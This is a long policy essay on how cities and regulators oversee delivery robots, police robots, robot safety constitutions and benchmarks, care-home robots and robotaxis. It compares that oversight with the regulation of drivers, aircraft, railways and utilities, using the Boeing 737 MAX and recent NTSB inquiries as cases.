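Robots were operating in Glendale, California, before there were any rules for them. Councillors told reporters that the machines had appeared without warning and that the councillors did not at first know which company ran them. Ardy Kassakhian, then a councillor, saw a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person. The council considered a temporary ban, but in September 2026 it adopted a one-year pilot for two operators with 30 robots each. Butcher reported in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that the companies must first sign agreements on operating rules and that the city can cancel with 30 days' notice. Kassakhian, by then mayor, voted against the pilot.

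In December 2021 Toronto banned robots from pavements and cycle lanes until a provincial pilot was in place. Its accessibility committee, made up of councillors and members of the public, had asked for restrictions (Carey, 2021, *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots*). The committee gave the people most likely to be blocked by a robot a formal way to start the decision. But when Ontario's transport ministry licensed a company to run a delivery vehicle pilot in 2025, the council could only direct staff to write to the province and two privacy commissioners, according to a City of Toronto report.

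Santa Monica has had much less conflict. Trevor Thomas, who manages the city's programme, told Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* that complaints were infrequent. Pavement-robot companies have also been more willing than driverless-car companies to share data with cities. Coco's robots can report obstacles such as badly parked scooters to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. Camron Bridgford, who worked on a 2021 pilot in four cities, pointed out that missing pavements and poor kerb ramps are the biggest barriers to getting around. Banning robots would not fix these problems, although a robot can make a narrow pavement harder to use.

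Britain has no national framework for pavement robots, so councils have been approving operations one at a time. The walking charity Living Streets wants a ban. According to a poll in its paper *My pavements are not for sale*, half of Britons think the robots should not be allowed on pavements, and four in five think they could cause problems for blind and disabled people. Most Britons have never encountered a delivery robot, so the poll measures worry more than experience. Some people in Sheffield have vandalised the robots.

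Bystanders cannot realistically give individual consent to robots on a pavement. A public decision can replace that consent only if disabled people take part and the council can later change the decision. In September 2025, a delivery robot and a man's motorised wheelchair collided in Los Angeles. Pedestrians in Chicago reported stepping into the road to let robots pass, which a wheelchair user cannot do.

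### Votes on police robots

A 2021 California law, Assembly Bill 481, requires police to get their elected governing body to approve a written policy at a public meeting before they buy or use certain military equipment, including remotely controlled ground robots. Police must also report on the equipment's use every year.

San Francisco's police sought approval under this law for robots they mostly used to inspect bombs. Their draft policy allowed a robot to kill when a risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other option. An officer would control the robot, which could carry an explosive charge. Dallas police had used a robot this way to kill a gunman in 2016. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. Supporters argued that a robot could stop a mass shooter without risking officers' lives. Opponents feared that police would kill more readily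 from a distance.

Local ordinances need a second vote, which is usually a formality. Protesters pressed the supervisors during the week between the votes. On 6 December the supervisors reversed themselves, temporarily barred lethal use and sent the question back to committee. The first vote suggests that the board had not thought the policy through. But without the law, the police could have settled the matter in an internal manual, and residents might have learned of it only after a death.

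New York's police began using a robot dog, Boston Dynamics' Spot, without a comparable vote. Videos of it at a home invasion and in public housing caused an outcry that led the department to end its lease in April 2021. Two years later, Mayor Eric Adams announced that the police would buy two for $750,000, using money from seized assets. A 2020 city law requires the police to publish policies on surveillance technology and accept comments, but the council does not have to approve them. Voters had elected Adams, so bringing the robots back had some democratic basis, but the council never had to set terms for their use.

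### Robot constitutions

Statutes limit a robot's speed and weight, but a robot that takes spoken instructions also needs rules about which instructions to refuse. Google DeepMind's first "robot constitution" was a set of safety prompts for the language model that chose tasks for its office robots. The prompts instructed the model to avoid tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped when the force on a joint passed a threshold, and people nearby had a physical off switch. OODA Loop's *Google wrote a 'Robot Constitution'* (2024) reports that the company ran 53 robots through more than 77,000 trials in seven months.

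Rules that simple would make a robot useless in a kitchen. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, developed a way to generate more detailed ones from data:

1. Take an ordinary picture of a home or office.
2. Ask a model to suggest a dangerous change, such as a small child beside the robot, and generate the altered picture.
3. Have the model invent good and bad instructions for that scene, and a rule that would prevent the bad ones.
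4. Combine thousands of rules, keeping a new one only if it adds something and creates no ethical conflict.
5. Invent a case in which a rule gives the wrong answer, amend the rule, and repeat.

Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being illustrates the fifth step, in which the software amends its rules. Read strictly, the law would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the software amends it to minimise harm. In one test, amendments raised a generated constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best constitution agreed with human judgements 84.3 per cent of the time on the researchers' benchmark, ASIMOV, and did better than human-written ones.

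A constitution is simple to use. The software puts its text in front of each request and asks the model whether the proposed action breaks a rule. Anyone can read and edit the rules, so they are much easier to discuss than the weights in a neural network. But they can be vague. One generated rule reads "I should move slowly and predictably when working near humans", which leaves the model to decide what "slowly" means beside a person with a walking frame.

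Sermanet and colleagues do not propose a universal constitution, because laws and cultures differ, and they want people to review the rules before using them. A factory might require robots to freeze when anyone approaches, while a hospital needs them to work close to patients. In practice, the company that builds or buys the robot would make that choice. AI companies have asked members of the public to help write principles for chatbots, but Sermanet and colleagues drew their rules from images, and people supplied only the 1,140 labels used to test them. The people affected by a particular robot had no special role in the labelling.

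### What the benchmarks test

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of ASIMOV, also from Google DeepMind. The researchers turned American hospital injury reports into written scenarios and short videos, and had five people judge each one. The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3 per cent of the written scenarios. On video, GPT-5's accuracy was 40 per cent lower and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 per cent lower.

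The models had most trouble with a robot's own physical limits. In one test, a model was told, for example, that the robot could not lift more than 20 kilograms, and had to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely lift. The models broke such limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Smaller models, which respond fast enough to run on a robot, were generally less accurate than large ones, although more time to reason helped models of any size. A robot about to catch a falling patient has to balance speed against accuracy, as a driverless car does.

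Newer systems perform better. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a test of whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when unsure. In November the company released another test, with hundreds of dangerous orders disguised as harmless ones. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for the earlier model. The company also reported that its newest robot software increased safe task completion by 43 per cent when people were near. How reassuring that is depends on the starting rate, because a proportional rise of 43 per cent would take a rate of 50 per cent to about 72 per cent, and a rate of 65 per cent to about 93 per cent.

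Outside tests have produced more worrying results. Researchers at Robocurve placed a doll representing a baby beside a baguette and told robots to stab the object that was not the bread. The robots exceeded the accepted risk threshold in 27 per cent of trials, and in 88 per cent when the researchers blurred the camera images, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. This earlier research does not show how Google's newest model would perform, but it suggests that robots should be tested with dirty lenses and in bad light.

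A benchmark also differs from an inspection. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of the field, found that earlier benchmarks mostly scored text answers and covered only a limited part of what happens when a machine acts. *ARC* (2026) describes DeepMind's July test as necessary but insufficient, because the test neither certifies a whole system nor settles what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Passing such tests also doesn't show that the staff of a hospital ward, for example, want the robot there.

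### Public input and inspection

A city could require an operator to publish the rules its robots follow around bystanders and invite the people who use a street to amend them. Blind residents might ask for a sound they can tell apart from a bicycle's, and a neighbour might want that sound to stop at night. The council would have to choose between these requests, a decision an engineer now makes alone.

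The rules would need to be specific enough to check. For example, a robot 0.6 metres wide and a wheelchair 0.7 metres wide can pass each other on a 1.5-metre pavement with 20 centimetres to spare, but not on a 1.2-metre pavement. On the narrower pavement, the rule should require the robot to back up to a place where the wheelchair can get by. An inspector with a wheelchair and a tape measure could test this in an afternoon, without seeing any code. The inspector could also block the robot's path, cover a camera and time how long the company takes to collect a broken machine. Councilmember Elen Asatryan raised the concern about collecting broken machines in Glendale.

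Companies could reasonably object that such inspections cost too much for a small robot that moves at walking pace and is far less dangerous than the delivery van it might replace. A city could match the checks to the risk, requiring little more than an identification number and injury reports for the lightest robots and a full test for DoorDash's 350-pound Dot. For robots of any weight, someone other than the operator should count the collisions. Otherwise, Chicago's council will have to rely on petitions and company assurances when it votes in 2027.

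### Consent in care homes

Pedestrians can cross the road to avoid a robot or complain about it to a councillor, but a care-home resident may meet the same robot in the corridor every day, depend on the staff who introduced it and be unable to move elsewhere. Dementia can also make it hard to understand that a machine is recording, or that a robotic seal is not alive.

The home manager's permission covers only the home's use of the robot, and a relative's signature may not reflect the resident's wishes. Residents who can decide should decide for themselves, and should be able to change their minds without losing any care. In England, the Mental Capacity Act requires staff to act in the best interests of a person who lacks the capacity to decide, and to consider that person's wishes and feelings. A resident who pushes a robot away or becomes distressed has expressed a wish, even if a relative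 agreed to the robot months earlier.

Decisions about robots in shared rooms are harder. In a care home with 40 residents, 30 might welcome a robot in the lounge, four might object and six might be unable to give a view. A majority vote would impose the robot on the four, who may have no other place to sit with company. Requiring everyone to agree would let one person deprive 30 others of something they enjoy. The home could limit the robot to certain hours or keep a second, equally pleasant room free of it, and review the arrangement with residents. A robot that records video needs stricter limits, since visitors and care workers cannot avoid its cameras either.

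Some care home residents may prefer a robot to a stranger when they need help to reach the toilet, because they find it less humiliating. A ban would take away that choice. Lifting robots can also reduce the strain on care workers' backs. But a home could buy robots, cut staff and then make residents choose between the robot and a long wait. Consent means little under those conditions, so care inspectors would need to check staffing as well as the robots.

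Safety software cannot resolve this by itself. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that can detect people entering a robot's work area and are meant to stop the robot. That suits a factory, but in a care home, a robot that freezes whenever someone comes close could block the corridor for a resident with a walking frame, and one that keeps moving could knock the resident over. Residents know which they fear more, but the machinery rules do not require the maker or the home to ask them.

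## How does this compare with the oversight of drivers, aircraft, railways and utilities?

Governments have spent a century or more learning to oversee older machines and services. The table applies the five accountability questions to four of these and to the newer machines. The entries mainly describe American practice.

| | Who sets the rule? | Who must report? | Who judges? | What consequence? | How does the rule change? |
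|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | Legislatures, and councils for some speed limits | Drivers, after serious crashes | Police and courts | Points, fines, loss of licence, prison | Statute or council vote |
| Aircraft | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Airlines, repair stations, makers | FAA, with separate crash investigators | Grounding, compulsory repairs, fines | Rulemaking with public comment |
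| Railways and metros | Safety regulators, and the operator within their rules | Operator | Safety regulator, with separate crash investigators | Orders, loss of safety approval | Rulemaking, or a vote by the operator's public owners |
| Utilities | State commission | Utility | Commission, after hearings | Refused price rises, fines | A new case that residents can join |
| Driverless cars | Mostly the company | Company, after crashes | Federal and state regulators, juries | Recall, loss of permit, damages | Usually a company update |
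| Delivery robots | Company, within state or city limits | Often nobody | City or state, if it issues permits | Loss of permit | Council or legislature |
| Signal control | City engineers and suppliers | Usually nobody | Council, if it asks | Rarely any | Council policy or a new contract |

The table has fuller answers for the older systems, but people have died under all of them, sometimes because the body named there did not do its job.

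### Human drivers

Most people take a road test once, often as teenagers, and may then drive for 60 years. After the test, the state depends on police to notice bad driving and on courts to judge it. In California, most moving violations add one point to a driver's record, and a driver who gets four points in 12 months can lose their licence.

Licence points do not work for a fleet. Suppose Waymo's software makes a one-point error once every million miles. At that rate, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would make the error about once in 83 years, while Waymo's fleet, which drives more than 4 million miles a week, would make it about four times a week. If California treated the fleet as one driver, it could suspend the licence within a week, even though the cars drove better than almost anyone. If it treated each of the roughly 3,900 cars as a driver, each would make the error about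 once in 19 years and none would come close to suspension. A regulator has to count errors per mile, which it can do only if companies report their mileage.

A motorist who learns to stop for school buses improves only their own driving, whereas a software release can correct a fault in every car in a fleet within days. A release can also introduce a new fault across the fleet, as Waymo's did in August 2025.

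On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, while three ordinary cars drove past. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the software prompted a remote agent in Michigan to say whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The agent answered "No", and the Waymo drove on. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them ordinary cars. Officials say human drivers commit the vast majority of Austin's thousands of school-bus violations, according to School Bus Fleet.

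Texas can ticket those five drivers, but the federal investigation covered only the Waymo. That difference is reasonable because finding out why the agent answered "No" could change the procedure for the whole fleet, while finding out why a motorist ignored the bus would help to correct only that motorist.

### Certificates for aircraft

Aviation regulators examine an aircraft before it enters service. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes three certificates that the FAA requires, one for the design, one for the factory and one for each finished aircraft. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines and repair stations must report serious failures, and the FAA can order every operator of a model to repair or reprogramme it.

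If an aircraft design has a new feature that no standard covers, the FAA can write special conditions for it. Federal car regulation has no equivalent for driving software. Aviation's record supports the stricter approach. From February 2009 to January 2025, no large American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never done all its certification work itself. In 2021 it had about 1,350 certification staff for some 1,600 manufacturers, so it authorised employees of some companies to test and inspect on its behalf. The Seattle office that mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners had about 40 people.

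Boeing's 737 dates from 1967, and the FAA approved every later version as an amendment to the original design. The 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected how the nose pitched up. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically in certain rare conditions. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle at which it met the air.

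Boeing changed the design of MCAS in March 2016, soon after test flights began. That September the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including the MCAS logic, to Boeing. The FAA did not receive full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019, according to an audit that Elias summarises.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down, more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. After the crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times its own limit, and that the fleet would suffer about 15 crashes over its life without a software fix. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, relying on new instructions to pilots. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a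 similar failure, killing 157.

Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They blamed Boeing's engineering and management, and "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, almost 40 per cent of respondents had felt undue pressure. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The staff answered that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the rules were faulty.

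Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The new law bars companies from pressuring employees who act for the FAA, and bars the FAA from rewarding its own staff for meeting certification deadlines. Makers of large airliners must disclose how their automated systems can fail. The law also set up a 24-person panel to review delegation, with seats for unions, airlines and manufacturers but none for passengers or bereaved families.

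Boeing's problems continued after the reform. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA capped production of the MAX and sought $3.1 million in fines for that and other alleged violations, according to Fortune (2025). The cap probably hurt Boeing far more than the fines.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final certificates for MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, so officials could compare the company's inspections with their own. The findings were similar, and the FAA gave the task back to Boeing in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). State regulators could check a robotaxi company's judgement the same way, by repeating a sample of its safety tests and comparing the results. They would need enough staff, which the FAA's Seattle office lacked.

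### Reporting without blame

American pilots can report their own mistakes with little fear of punishment. Since 1976, the FAA has had their confidential reports collected by NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days usually avoids a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

The Lion Air crash shows what can happen when a crew leaves something out of its report. The same aircraft had nearly the same emergency the day before. A third pilot in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the system pushing the nose down, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings afterwards but did not mention the switches, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, so the next crew did not know what had saved the flight.

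Remote agents, technicians and test drivers similarly see near misses that robotaxi companies do not have to report. An agent who gave a car the wrong answer is more likely to admit it if they won't be fired for it. A confidential reporting scheme for these workers would be cheap, and the 2020 law already requires one at aircraft manufacturers.

Aviation's reporting scheme works partly because many airlines fly the same models, so NASA can publish a report without identifying the airline. A report about a robotaxi in Phoenix would make the company easy to identify. Protection for workers must also not extend to their employer. Cruise, as a company, failed to tell regulators that its car had dragged a woman, and a scheme that excused that failure would have made the public less safe.

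### Independent investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but does not write rules or punish anyone. Its independence matters because a regulator's own decisions may have helped cause a crash, as the FAA's approval of the MAX did. The board determines the probable cause and makes recommendations. The transport secretary must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department, but may reject them. After Elaine Herzberg's death in Arizona, the board recommended in 2019 that NHTSA require companies testing driverless cars to submit safety self-assessments, but NHTSA left them voluntary.

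The board's second current robotaxi inquiry concerns a child hit by a Waymo in Santa Monica. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the empty Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside a primary school on 23 January when a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road in front of the Waymo. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit the child, who had minor injuries.

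The speed limit there was 25 mph, and a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet back, so a traffic court would find no speeding offence. Investigators can also ask whether the software should slow the car further beside a queue of cars outside a school at 8.30 am. Under the braking assumptions used earlier for the street with parked cars, a car needs about 7.9 metres to stop from 17 mph and 6.6 metres from 15 mph. Investigators could conclude that the car's programming, the school's drop-off arrangements or the boundary of the 15 mph zone should change, even if nobody broke a rule.

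The inquiries are slow. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the Austin case could take 12 to 14 months, while Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected 12 to 24 months. The board later added a violation from 25 March to the case, according to Audacy. Waymo will probably have replaced the software involved by the time the board publishes its final report, but findings about how the company trains remote agents or tests a release should stay useful for longer. The preliminary report has already helped by making public, 50 days after the incident, the question the software sent to a remote agent and the agent's answer.

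In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board on the same model, to cover harmful software of all kinds. Delivery robots and traffic signals need such a board more than robotaxis do, because no independent body routinely investigates the injuries they cause.

### Railways and driverless metros

Trains have driven themselves for decades. London's Victoria line has run automatically between stations since 1968, with a driver aboard to operate the doors. Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983.

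A metro usually has one operator that is responsible for the trains, track, stations and software. In Britain, the operator needs safety approval from the Office of Rail and Road, and a separate body investigates accidents. Many operators are publicly owned. Voters around San Francisco have elected the directors of BART, the regional rail system, since 1974, so passengers who dislike how the trains run can vote against the directors.

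Public ownership does not guarantee safety. In June 2009 a faulty track circuit on Washington, DC's publicly owned metro failed to detect a stopped train, and the automatic control system let another train run into it, killing nine people. The regional committee that oversaw the metro's safety could not make it fix anything. Congress strengthened federal oversight in 2012, but a new commission with enforcement powers did not take over until 2019.

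Britain has copied the railways' idea of making one body responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the car drives. The company would still be responsible if a remote agent made a mistake or a supplier's sensor was faulty.

The physical protection around a metro is much harder to copy. Operators keep people off the track with fences, tunnels and often platform doors, so engineers can list nearly everything a train might meet. A robotaxi or delivery robot shares an open street with children, dogs and road crews, so no approval can cover every situation in advance. Regulators therefore need to watch these machines in use far more closely than driverless trains.

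### Utility commissions and funded objectors

A utility commission decides what a monopoly may charge and what service it must provide. A power company, for example, must normally serve everyone in its area. If it wants to raise prices, it must open its accounts, answer questions and defend the request at hearings. Customers and organised groups can challenge its evidence.

Residents can rarely match a power company's lawyers, so some states make utilities pay groups, called intervenors, that take part in regulatory cases. In May 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission awarded $289,380 to The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group, for contributing to a decision on how quickly companies must connect customers (*Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network*, 2026). Utilities recover these payments from their customers. NARUC, the association of American utility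 regulators, put California's total at $10 million to $15 million a year, or roughly 25 to 40 cents per resident.

This money pays for expertise. According to Sforza's *Ratepayers Spend Millions to Save Billions on Utilities*, TURN received $24.8 million between 2020 and early 2024 and had 12 lawyers and five analysts. By the group's own accounting, it saved Californians hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of the evidence in favour of this funding comes from groups that receive it. The Environmental Defense Fund, which co-published *How Intervenor Compensation Strengthens Utility Decision-Making*, had a claim pending in California in December 2025. NARUC noted that California neither audits the programme regularly nor has specific measures of its success.

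Utility regulation has other weaknesses. Sforza reports that critics accuse the CPUC of rubber-stamping price rises. Utilities nationwide asked for a record $18.3 billion in price rises in 2023, according to American Economic Liberties Project's *Help Customers and Consumer Advocates Participate in Rate Cases*, which counts only ten states with working compensation schemes. AI Now Institute's *Regulate Public-Utility Commissions to Ensure Meaningful Public Participation* counts 20 that have authorised one, but some of these have paid little or nothing. Payment can also be slow. CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2025) lists a claim for $509,228, filed in June 2024, that staff had not resolved about 17 months later, a delay that could bankrupt a small group.

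Few ordinary customers attend utility hearings, and this is an old complaint. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Involvement Pays for Consumer Groups* reported the view that people stayed away because utility matters seemed "mysterious". Paying specialists strengthens the challenge to the company but does not bring many more residents to hearings.

The California commission that pays TURN also decides whether Waymo may charge for rides. But the compensation law covers only electricity, gas, water and telephone cases, so groups that contest a robotaxi permit normally work unpaid. Waymo gives about 357,000 rides a week in California, so a charge of two cents a ride would raise about $370,000 a year, more than TURN's award in May.

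### Utility, taxi firm or carmaker?

The legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman has argued for extending utility regulation to newer kinds of infrastructure, including internet platforms. The case is strongest when large providers have a cost advantage, people need the service to do other things, and users have little protection if a provider exploits or excludes them. A robotaxi fleet meets the first condition, because a company can spread the cost of its software over every car it adds. It does not yet meet the second or third, because people in San Francisco can take a bus or a taxi with a driver instead of a Waymo.

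Treating Waymo as a utility today might even help the company. Commissions usually protect a utility from competitors and allow it a reasonable profit, and a market leader would welcome both. The case for utility regulation would be stronger if a city replaced bus routes with robotaxis. Residents without cars would then depend on a private fleet and need guaranteed service and some control over fares.

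Taxi regulation is a better model for robotaxi service on the street. Cities have long limited the number of taxis, set fares and required some cars to carry wheelchairs. These rules have also protected existing permit holders. New York's cap on taxis pushed the price of a permit above $1 million by 2014, and many drivers who had borrowed to buy one were ruined when Uber arrived. A cap on robotaxis could enrich whichever company got its permits first, unless the permits expired and the city offered them again.

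Neither utility nor taxi regulation covers how the software drives. Aircraft certification is the closest precedent for that. Utility and taxi rules also developed around customers, which leaves out a cyclist whom a robotaxi passes too closely. Hearings modelled on those for utilities would have to admit people who never ride in robotaxis and pay for their participation.

### Frequent updates and few companies

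An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, while robotaxi companies change their software many times a year. If every update needed the kind of approval an airliner needs, cars with dangerous faults would stay on the road while officials reviewed the fixes. Even without such approval, Waymo took weeks to repair its school-bus fault.

Aviation deals with this by separating minor changes from major ones, which receive more scrutiny. The MAX shows the danger of relying on the maker's description of a change. Boeing had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a strong reason to present the MAX as a modest revision. The international experts who reviewed the MAX also urged the FAA to examine the cumulative effect of small changes.

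The size of a change is even harder to judge in software that learns from examples. A regulator could instead run the old and new versions through the same simulated streets and examine any update that changed how the cars behaved near school buses, road crews or people crossing the street. The company could release all other updates immediately.

Having only a few companies to oversee makes such checks affordable, but it can also make a regulator reluctant to act. The FAA could not easily ground Boeing's best-selling jet without disrupting airlines worldwide, and it did so only after China and the European Union had. California could bar Waymo from freeways in November because passengers had other ways to travel. A city that comes to depend on one fleet will find it harder to give such an order.
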